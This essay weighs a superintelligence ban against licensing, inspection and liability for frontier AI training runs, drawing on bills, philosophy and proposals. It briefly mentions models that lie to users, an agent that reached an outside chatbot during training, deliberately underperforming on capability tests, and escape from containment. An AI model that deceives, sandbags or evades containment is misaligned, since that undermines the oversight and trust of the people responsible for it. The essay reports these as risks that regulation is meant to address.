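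The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause less capable but still advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This licensing scheme would not cover superintelligence, which would remain illegal regardless of the evidence for its safety unless Congress changed the law. That ban is stricter than the Statement, whose signatories would allow superintelligence once their two conditions were met.

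The bill's definition of what it forbids changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that this described models already on sale. The version of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also ban what it calls precursor characteristics, including a system's ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to modify its own functions, or to deceive humans. It will be hard to set the limits of the deception clause. Scher and colleagues say that current models already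 lie to their users despite their developers' efforts, so the clause, read literally, would cover systems well below superintelligence.

Under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee when that article was written. Some employees of AI companies support it, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who told the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

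### A right not to be exposed to danger

Cerón Uribe's remark depends on the idea that a gamble can be wrong even if it succeeds. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, supports this idea in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others. On this view, the person who creates the danger owes a justification to each person exposed, and showing a net benefit to society is not enough.

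One objection is that such a right would forbid driving and medicine, since a doctor who treats a patient with an infectious disease puts the next patient at some risk. In their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis. The usual solution is to allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, but this rule can justify ruining a few people for the sake of small gains to very many.

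Hansson's own answer is an exception under which a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can qualify because pedestrians also take buses and receive parcels, and most people both create and face the danger at different times. Medicine can qualify too, since nearly everyone expects to be a patient.

Frontier training fits Hansson's exception badly, at least so far. A farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable danger on the shareholders of Anthropic or OpenAI, who stand to gain much more from a successful training run than she does. Amodei expects enormous gains in medicine and in reducing poverty, so he could answer that she will benefit too, and she might. But whether the arrangement works to her advantage depends on how large the danger is, and nobody has records from which to estimate it, as they do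 for road traffic. Applying the exception therefore still requires evidence of safety. According to Hayenhjelm and Wolff, theories of this kind do worst with new risks to very large populations, such as climate change.

### Two ways to count a complaint

Contractualism is another attempt to protect individuals without forbidding all risky activity. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. To test this, we compare the strongest complaint any one person has against allowing the act with the strongest complaint any one person has against forbidding it. Complaints are not added up across people, so a million people's headaches never outweigh one person's death.

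Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's complaint when she faces only a risk of harm. The *ex ante* ("beforehand") test measures it by her prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so a one in a million chance of death gives her only a very small complaint. Johann Frick defends a version of this test in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). The *ex post* ("afterwards") test measures complaints by the losses people will actually suffer. Sophia Reibetanz argues in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know a policy will kill someone, that person's complaint is the full loss of a life, even though we cannot yet say who it is.

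Suppose a city adds a chemical to the drinking water of 100 million people. It spares each of them a few days of stomach trouble a year, but each has an independent one in a million chance of a fatal reaction. Beforehand, this looks worth the risk for everyone, so nobody can reasonably reject it and it passes the ex ante test. But about 100 people will die. The chance that nobody dies is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of 100 million, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The ex post test therefore compares a death with a few days of stomach trouble, and the chemical fails.

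Now suppose the danger is shared. There is a one in a million chance that the chemical is poisonous to everybody, in which case all 100 million people die, and otherwise it harms no one.

| | Separate dangers | One shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average number of deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
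| Ex ante test | Permits | Permits |
| Ex post test, discounting each loss by the chance that anyone suffers it | Forbids | Permits |

In the last line, the ex post test forbids the policy that kills 100 people but permits the one that might kill everybody, even though it is supposed to be the stricter test. A training run that could end in human extinction belongs in the right-hand column. Someone could count every possible death at full weight, however unlikely, but then the remotest chance of killing one person would rule out almost anything, and the paralysis would return. Waiting to see who actually dies doesn't help either, because the decision has to be made now.

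So the ex post test gives an opponent of the gamble no extra support, and the opponent has to rely on how large each person's own chance of death is. If that chance were one in ten million, the run would probably pass both tests as long as it offered a decent benefit. At 10 per cent, a healthy person could reject it on either test for nearly any benefit. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, though he now stresses that the right choices could make the risks very small. A person asked to accept a danger somewhere in that range, without being told where, has a good reason to refuse until somebody narrows it down. That supports demanding evidence but not a permanent ban, because the reason to refuse would disappear if the evidence was good.

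Contractualism may also be too narrow. Because it compares people one at a time, it cannot account for the fact that if everyone died at once, nobody would be left to carry on, which many people would call the worst thing about extinction.

### What delay costs

Amodei trained as a biologist and came to AI hoping to speed up the search for treatments, including for diseases that had affected his own family. If he is right about what AI can do, a more capable model would have helped save some of the people who will die during a halt. A contractualist has to count their complaints too.

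Suppose that a training run has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that the model leads to a cure in time to give a woman dying of an incurable disease 20 more years. If we ignore the little time she has left, she gains an average of 0.95 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.8 years from the run. A healthy child with 80 years ahead of her loses an average of 0.05 × 80 = 4 years. The woman's complaint against forbidding the run is therefore nearly as strong as the child's complaint against allowing it. If the chance of killing everyone were 1 per cent, the woman's complaint would be about five times as strong as the child's, and if it were 10 per cent, the child's would be more than twice as strong as the woman's.

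These numbers are invented, and the method ignores the difference between putting one person in mortal danger and failing to rescue another. Most of us think the first is worse. Few people, for example, would let a doctor expose a healthy child to a 5 per cent risk of death, without consent, to save another patient. If this view is right, the child's complaint should count for more than the calculation allows. But the patient's complaint should still outweigh the child's if the danger is small enough, so those who insist on evidence of safety cannot ignore the harm of delay.

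Those who would forbid the training reply that only part of AI's benefit depends on it. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The MIRI draft would let researchers keep using existing models and building specialised ones. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would still forgo some benefits. The size of that loss depends on how far specialised tools can advance without more capable general models, which nobody knows.

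A ban might also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would lift it. If researchers can learn how to control powerful models only by working with them, a ban "until it is safe" would never end. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems could soon make a long pause unnecessary by doing the alignment research themselves. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to build. That is a reason to distrust a short pause, but it doesn't show that their own proposal would work. Their proposal requires a consensus about superintelligence from scientists who could study only much weaker models.

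How bad a very long halt would be depends partly on values. Some influential writers on existential risk put a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" in the same category of catastrophe as extinction. By their definition, the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill might itself be such a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think few people would agree. They argue it is dangerous to give a tiny, unrepresentative group privileged influence over humanity's fate, and they want many more people to help decide which risks are worth taking. Their argument is a good reason for the Statement's second condition.

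### Whether a ban is feasible

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and his opponents at MIRI largely share that worry if one country stops alone. They estimate that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they give the halt perhaps a couple of years.

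This counts more against the Sanders and Casar bill than against the treaty. The bill would impose a domestic pause immediately and direct the government to seek agreements abroad. Casar has acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. A supporter can answer that the United States could more credibly ask other countries to stop if it had already stopped, but six months is a short time to negotiate a treaty.

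Neither proposal has much chance politically at the moment. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports, although he seemed to mean AI in general. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will and suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

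But a lack of will to stop does not make stopping impossible. Suppose two developers would each stop if the other did. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, and both carry on, but this does not show that they could not stop together.

The technical case for a treaty is that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to track than software. But Scher and colleagues say that their plan would fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with far less computing power, and that a government might hide a facility. The nuclear precedent is mixed. They note that observers generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. By MIRI's own reasoning, a superintelligence treaty could not survive even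 one such failure, whereas a nuclear treaty can survive four.

Enforcement also has dangers. Governments would track chips, interview researchers and inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against a catastrophe do net harm. Letting a state inspect every large computer to prevent a catastrophe would be a fair example, though the size of the risk depends on how narrowly the law defines the state's powers.

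Amodei also argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build the technology instead. He thinks a responsible company in the lead can raise its rivals' standards, because good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy them. He admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Whether this works depends on how the careful company changes what the others do. Suppose a careless developer's project has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a careful one's has a 2 per cent chance, and the two dangers are independent. If the careful company joins in without changing the careless developer's risk, the total rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8 per cent. If its example halves that developer's risk to 5 per cent, the total falls to 6.9 per cent, and everybody is safer than if it had stayed out. The careful company could then claim Hansson's exception, since the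 people it exposes would be better off. Scher and colleagues would dispute the 2 per cent, because they believe that nobody, however careful, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. An outsider would also want to see the halving demonstrated. Amodei says he believes Anthropic's record validates the strategy, but he is judging his own company.

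## The case for licensing training runs

A licensing law would require a developer to submit its safety argument to a public body and get permission before starting a training run. Supporters argue that the body with the authority to decide would then have to see the evidence before approving a run.

With most products, governments can wait until something goes wrong. A court then makes the manufacturer pay, which makes other manufacturers careful. But no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer less than it should. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) says that people support licensing partly because the harms could be severe and liability applies only after they happen.

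Inspecting a finished model before its release could also be too late. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a model from a poorly secured computing cluster as soon as the model exists. OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot during training. And a company might never release a model that it uses to build the next one.

The argument is weak on timing, because there is no new model to steal or lose control of before a run starts. A regulator could therefore catch much of the danger by requiring permission partway through. Supporters of earlier permission can answer that security has to be ready before there are weights to protect. Officials will also find it much harder to refuse permission once a company has spent billions of dollars on a run.

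### What the power to refuse changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's methods would suit frontier models, and calls the general approach *approval regulation*. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report certain test results, but it was not approval regulation because it did not link those results to a veto.

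The veto makes firms test more, because a regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that its model is safe. It would earn $10 billion from a safe model and lose $5 billion on a dangerous one, although other people might lose far more. Releasing the model untested earns it 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = $8.5 billion on average. A perfect test would raise that to $9 billion, because the developer would hold back a dangerous model, so the test is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer. If a regulator requires 99 per cent confidence, the developer cannot release the model untested and earns nothing without a test, so the same test is worth $9 billion.

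A veto also gives firms a reason to hide bad results. To raise confidence that a model is safe from 90 to 99 per cent, a test that every safe model passes must catch ten out of eleven dangerous ones. But if a developer can secretly make ten independent attempts and report only a pass, a dangerous model gets through 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or about 61 per cent, of the time. A reported pass then supports only about 94 per cent confidence. Carpenter and Ezell list among the conditions for approval regulation that the regulator can see when a test has taken place. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and registered products, but a developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. A licensing law would therefore need to make developers either register tests in advance or admit inspectors.

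Carpenter and Ezell describe another incentive that works over a longer period. Drug companies make most of their money from new products, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they next apply. Frontier developers also release one model after another and would normally have the same incentive. But a developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of its competitors would care much less about later applications, so the incentive would be weakest for the most dangerous run.

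Several of the other conditions hold fairly well for frontier training. There are few developers, and their data centres are hard to hide. But a model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, because a drug remains the same molecule after approval, while developers keep retraining models and connecting them to new tools. Measuring a model's danger is even harder. Drug regulators mostly know where to look for trouble, such as in the liver, and trials can include enough patients to estimate how often it occurs. No one has a comparable list of places to look for trouble in frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, but they note that its standards developed along with the science of drug testing. A licensing body might likewise improve safety tests by requiring them, although it would have to make its first decisions before those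 improvements.

### A licence from application to appeal

Many later proposals build on *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one, but reserving licensing for the most dangerous activities. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would require one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would start with a duty to notify the government and turn it into a requirement for prior approval over time. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

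| Design | Permission before training | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly | Wide deployment |
| Salvador | Yes, for the largest projects | Deployment |
| Belfield | Eventually | Release, eventually |
| ControlAI | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Large computing facilities; applications built on a licensed model |
| Smith | One option among several | Hardware and deployment, separately or under a single licence |

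A developer would first notify the authority of its plans. Because a dishonest developer might not, Belfield would also have the operators of the largest data centres send auditors anonymised reports of how heavily their chips are used. Auditors could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and auditors could make this check without seeing what the chip was computing. Belfield would let only compliant developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which would give developers a further reason to cooperate.

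ControlAI would license any computing facility that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and require each one to track its hardware and verify its customers. About 100 H100 chips can reach that speed, but they would need more than three years at full speed to perform the 10²⁵ FLOP at which a developer needs a training licence. The rule therefore covers facilities much smaller than a developer would normally use for such a run, which makes it harder to split a large run among several small facilities.

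Belfield suggests that the developer then apply by submitting a safety case for the run, covering the abilities and risks it expects, its security and its testing plans. ControlAI asks for plans to manage the risks, including how to shut down a system that becomes too dangerous. It also wants to ban systems that lack a robust safety case, although its text, presumably by mistake, bans those that have one. Under both proposals, the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do. The authority could turn that prediction into a limit and require a new application if the model proves more capable than predicted.

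An independent reviewer then assesses the application. Belfield would start with outside risk assessors or auditors and add approval by a regulator later. ControlAI would set up a commission immediately. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Scientists would advise the commission, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it. Because only a handful of companies would pay these fees, the commission might become reluctant to upset any of those companies.

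If the authority grants the licence, it attaches conditions. Smith would require secure facilities, protection against disloyal staff, and regular tests during training. The stricter the conditions, the closer the licence comes to a ban. Belfield cites a five-level scale of security from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and reports that no company in 2024 had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If a licence that year had required level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, nobody could have trained a frontier model.

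Regular tests become hold points only if training must stop until the authority approves the results. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can stop and resume without losing much work, though expensive chips may stand idle. Suppose a licence for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP allows training up to 10²⁵ FLOP and then requires a pause each time the total doubles. The developer would stop at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each review took two weeks, the pauses would add six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's postponement. Doubling is a cautious interval if abilities can appear within a threefold increase in computation, but an ability that appeared soon after one pause would go unreviewed until the next.

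The developer would need further permission to release the finished model. Under Belfield's plan, a dissatisfied regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Salvador's second approval would also come before deployment. Internal deployment is easier to overlook. ControlAI proposes no separate licence for it, although its regulator could attach conditions to the training licence. If a law required permission only for public release, a company could use a model internally to design its successor without applying.

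ControlAI would let an expert board order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and Belfield would have governments halt training runs that broke the rules. Suspending a licence works best while the model is still on the developer's computers, because it cannot recover stolen or published weights.

ControlAI does not describe any right of appeal, but a licensing law would need one. The law would also have to specify whether a developer could keep training during an appeal. Allowing this would mean that a suspension did little to contain an immediate danger, while forbidding it could delay the developer by months if the suspension was a mistake. If the case for licensing rests on legitimate authority, the people exposed to the run should also be able to appeal, since they have at least as much reason to challenge a permit as the developer has to challenge a refusal.

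### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Anthropic and Amodei proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
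2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

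These principles overlap with a licence but mostly let the developer decide whether to start a run. The first requires a company to assess a planned run but not to have the assessment approved. The second lets the run go ahead unless the government blocks it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's demand for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Such a process protects the developer as well as the public, but if it is slow, the run continues in the meantime.

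The fifth principle is closest to licensing. Developers would in effect need a licence if they had to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing a threshold, but officials would only have the power to stop them if it were up to officials to prove the safeguards inadequate. Amodei's wording, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, could mean either. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no figures for them, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

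In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman put the burden more clearly on the developer, writing that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They want the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. But they present these as shared industry standards and do not say that a public authority should judge whether a company has met them.

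The waiting period in the fourth principle is a response to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Amodei accepts that developers already use AI to speed up their work, but considers it dangerous for the full process to run without people. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI itself.

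Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each new model that "advances the frontier". During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. But it can use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that doing so is safe, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

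Two weeks gives researchers some time to study a model before they depend on it. But unlike a hold point, a waiting period ends automatically, even if nobody has looked at the model or the tests have gone badly. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could extend the wait or block the model, but it would have to act before the time ran out. In Anthropic's trial, only Anthropic can extend the wait.

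The wait may also slow development less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated it using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The figures are rough because they depend on that simulation's assumptions about how fast AI would improve itself. The wait is also one of Amodei's five principles, and an agency that blocked models under the fifth could cause much longer delays.

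### Filing before release in China

China already requires a form of prior approval for releasing some AI services, though not for training. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Although this is officially a filing, in practice the provider cannot launch until the regulator accepts it. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public in August 2023, after the authorities had cleared it. By the end of 2024, the regulator had recorded 302 services.

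China's 2024 technical standard shows how specific such a process can be. Providers prepare at least 2,000 questions to test what the model generates, and a separate set of at least 500 that it should refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from the separate set. Providers also check samples of their training data and of the model's ordinary answers.

China's experience shows that a regulator can process several hundred applications without ending AI development, but it provides much less evidence that licensing could prevent a catastrophe. The 2023 rules exempt research and development of AI that is not offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. The tests also focus on what a model says, including whether its answers undermine the state or official values. Officials can mark answers to 2,000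 questions fairly easily, but those answers are a poor guide to whether a model would escape its containment or help build the next model.

### What a compute threshold misses

Most licensing designs use a compute threshold to decide who has to apply, because developers know in advance how much computation a run will use but not what the model will be able to do. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had become a common threshold. ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of that, and about half of what Belfield says OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model.

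Training computation is a poor measure of danger, partly because so much improvement now comes after pretraining. A developer can improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, or give a model better tools or more time to reason. A law could count the computation used to train the original model as well as any further training, so that developers couldn't avoid the threshold by starting with someone else's model. But that total would not reflect improvements from better tools or longer reasoning, which add no training computation.

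Amodei would rather block models at capability thresholds than cap computation, and ControlAI wants its proposed regulator to use benchmarks of general intelligence alongside computation. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, so the two measures work better together. A regulator can use computation to decide who must apply before training, and capability tests to decide whether the developer may continue after each hold point. Developers might still deliberately do badly on the tests to avoid tighter conditions, which is another reason to have inspectors inside the company.

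It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and at that rate a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only about 10²⁵ in two years. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, a regulator would then have to lower the threshold tenfold. Raising it keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but lets more and more developers train models as capable as today's best without a licence.

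### Expertise, delay and established companies

A licensing body needs staff who can find the flaws in a developer's argument. Smith says that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government. He suggests that either the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories with large computers, could issue the licences. A new agency could also do it. Any of them would need its own technical staff and computing power, and would have to work fast. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

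Testing organisations are also at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's legislative framework and found that it covered the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Most of what the framework would need did not yet exist. Without competent reviewers, a licensing body would have to refuse everything or approve applications it did not understand. Refusing everything would amount to the ban that opponents of frontier training already want, and approving without understanding would produce the meaningless approvals that Westover and Sheffield fear. This is a reason to prefer Belfield's gradual approach to starting a full licensing system at once, since reviewers could practise on notified runs before approval became compulsory.

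The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the law can specify a risk report tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. He says that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own safety policy. If the law gave it the discretion, a licensing body could at least refuse an application that met the letter of the rules but failed to address an obvious danger. But the more discretion officials have, the harder it is for developers to know what they must do and for courts to tell whether officials acted fairly.

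Delay also has drawbacks. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn against taking a slowdown lightly, but they favour preparing now for a possible one with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" for a company, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

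If every American developer had to wait the same time for a licence, none would gain on the others, so a common rule should be easier to accept than a voluntary pause. But China could still catch up. If a two-month review before each run delayed every generation of models by two months, it would use up a large part of a six-month lead, but much less if developers prepared their applications while planning their runs. Belfield thinks the extra work would be modest, since companies plan frontier runs at length and start only one or two a year. To deal with Chinese competition, Amodei would combine domestic rules with chip export controls and stronger protection against theft. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, even though the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

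Licensing may also protect established companies from competitors. Smith warns that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful firms. Belfield replies that frontier training is already so expensive that hardly any start-up could attempt it, and that a high threshold would exempt smaller developers. But if regulators lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, licensing will reach companies that cannot afford a large compliance department. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few firms, because a regulator can then watch them all. If so, licensing would be easiest to run in the concentrated industry that its critics fear it would preserve.

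### The American Constitution

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and that a court must be able to review the restriction promptly. A training licence puts the burden on the developer, who must show that a run is safe enough before starting it. If courts treated training runs as protected speech, most of these licensing designs would be at serious risk of being struck down.

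Earlier rulings on software are mixed. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

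Neither case was about training a model. The government could argue that it was regulating an enormous computation because of its physical dangers, much as it regulates a laboratory. That argument seems fairly strong for licensing a training run, but weaker for licensing the publication of weights, because that looks more like publishing code. It would be weaker still if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's opinions. An American copy of China's test questions would almost certainly raise First Amendment problems, while tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon would be easier to defend.

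A president probably could not create a general licensing system alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and deciding who may train frontier models would very likely be such a decision. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

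## The case for powers to inspect and stop instead of licences

Some people who take the danger seriously would still let developers start without a licence. They want officials to have the power to inspect frontier companies and halt any training run that looks dangerous.

Supporters of powers to inspect and stop argue first that a licensing body has to decide before there is a model to test, while experts still disagree about the danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. It proposes letting companies choose how to manage the risks, but requiring them to disclose their evidence and having government bodies check their claims. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan,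 2025) similarly argues that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and officials find out how large the risks are.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because an official who halts a run also has to judge that it is dangerous, and experts may dispute that too. But she judges later, when she has test results and logs, and she only has to judge the runs that worry somebody.

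Another reason to avoid licences is that, as Westover and Sheffield fear, a permit could give false assurance. A permit can also stop victims from suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a heart catheter, because federal regulators had approved it before it went on sale. Congress could, however, write a licensing law that kept the right to sue. Inspection can also give false assurance, since a company can boast about the evaluators in its offices.

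A licence also delays every run. Suppose companies start ten frontier runs a year, one of them dangerous. A two-month review of each adds up to twenty months of waiting, eighteen of them for harmless runs. A perfect inspector would stop only the dangerous one. Real inspectors would miss some dangerous runs, so the time saved is worth it only if they rarely miss one that a licensing body would have caught. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks governments can broadly regulate domestic use of AI, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. If so, they would weaken a power to stop runs too.

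### Publicity and lawsuits

The commenter on Saunders's essay who put transparency ahead of authority wanted the public to know how capable the models were, how a company decides whether a model is safe, what it decided, and how staff can raise the alarm. Once the public knew this, the commenter expected natural mechanisms, such as staff resigning or legislators stepping in, to prevent huge problems.

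Outside criticism had some effect in October 2026, after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes within days. But the critics were mostly specialists, and they saw the text because somebody leaked it. They also had time to respond because a bill takes months to become law, whereas a training run can go wrong in an afternoon.

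Publicity also depends on companies reporting what happened. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The think tank attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. Anthropic concluded in June that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

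Liability could help control the risks. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, combines transparency with the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It also sets a three-year national "learning period" to keep states from passing a patchwork of precautionary rules. Courts would then judge a developer's care after the event, when they know much more about what happened. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025) likewise supports the view that well-designed liability suits uncertainty. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of.

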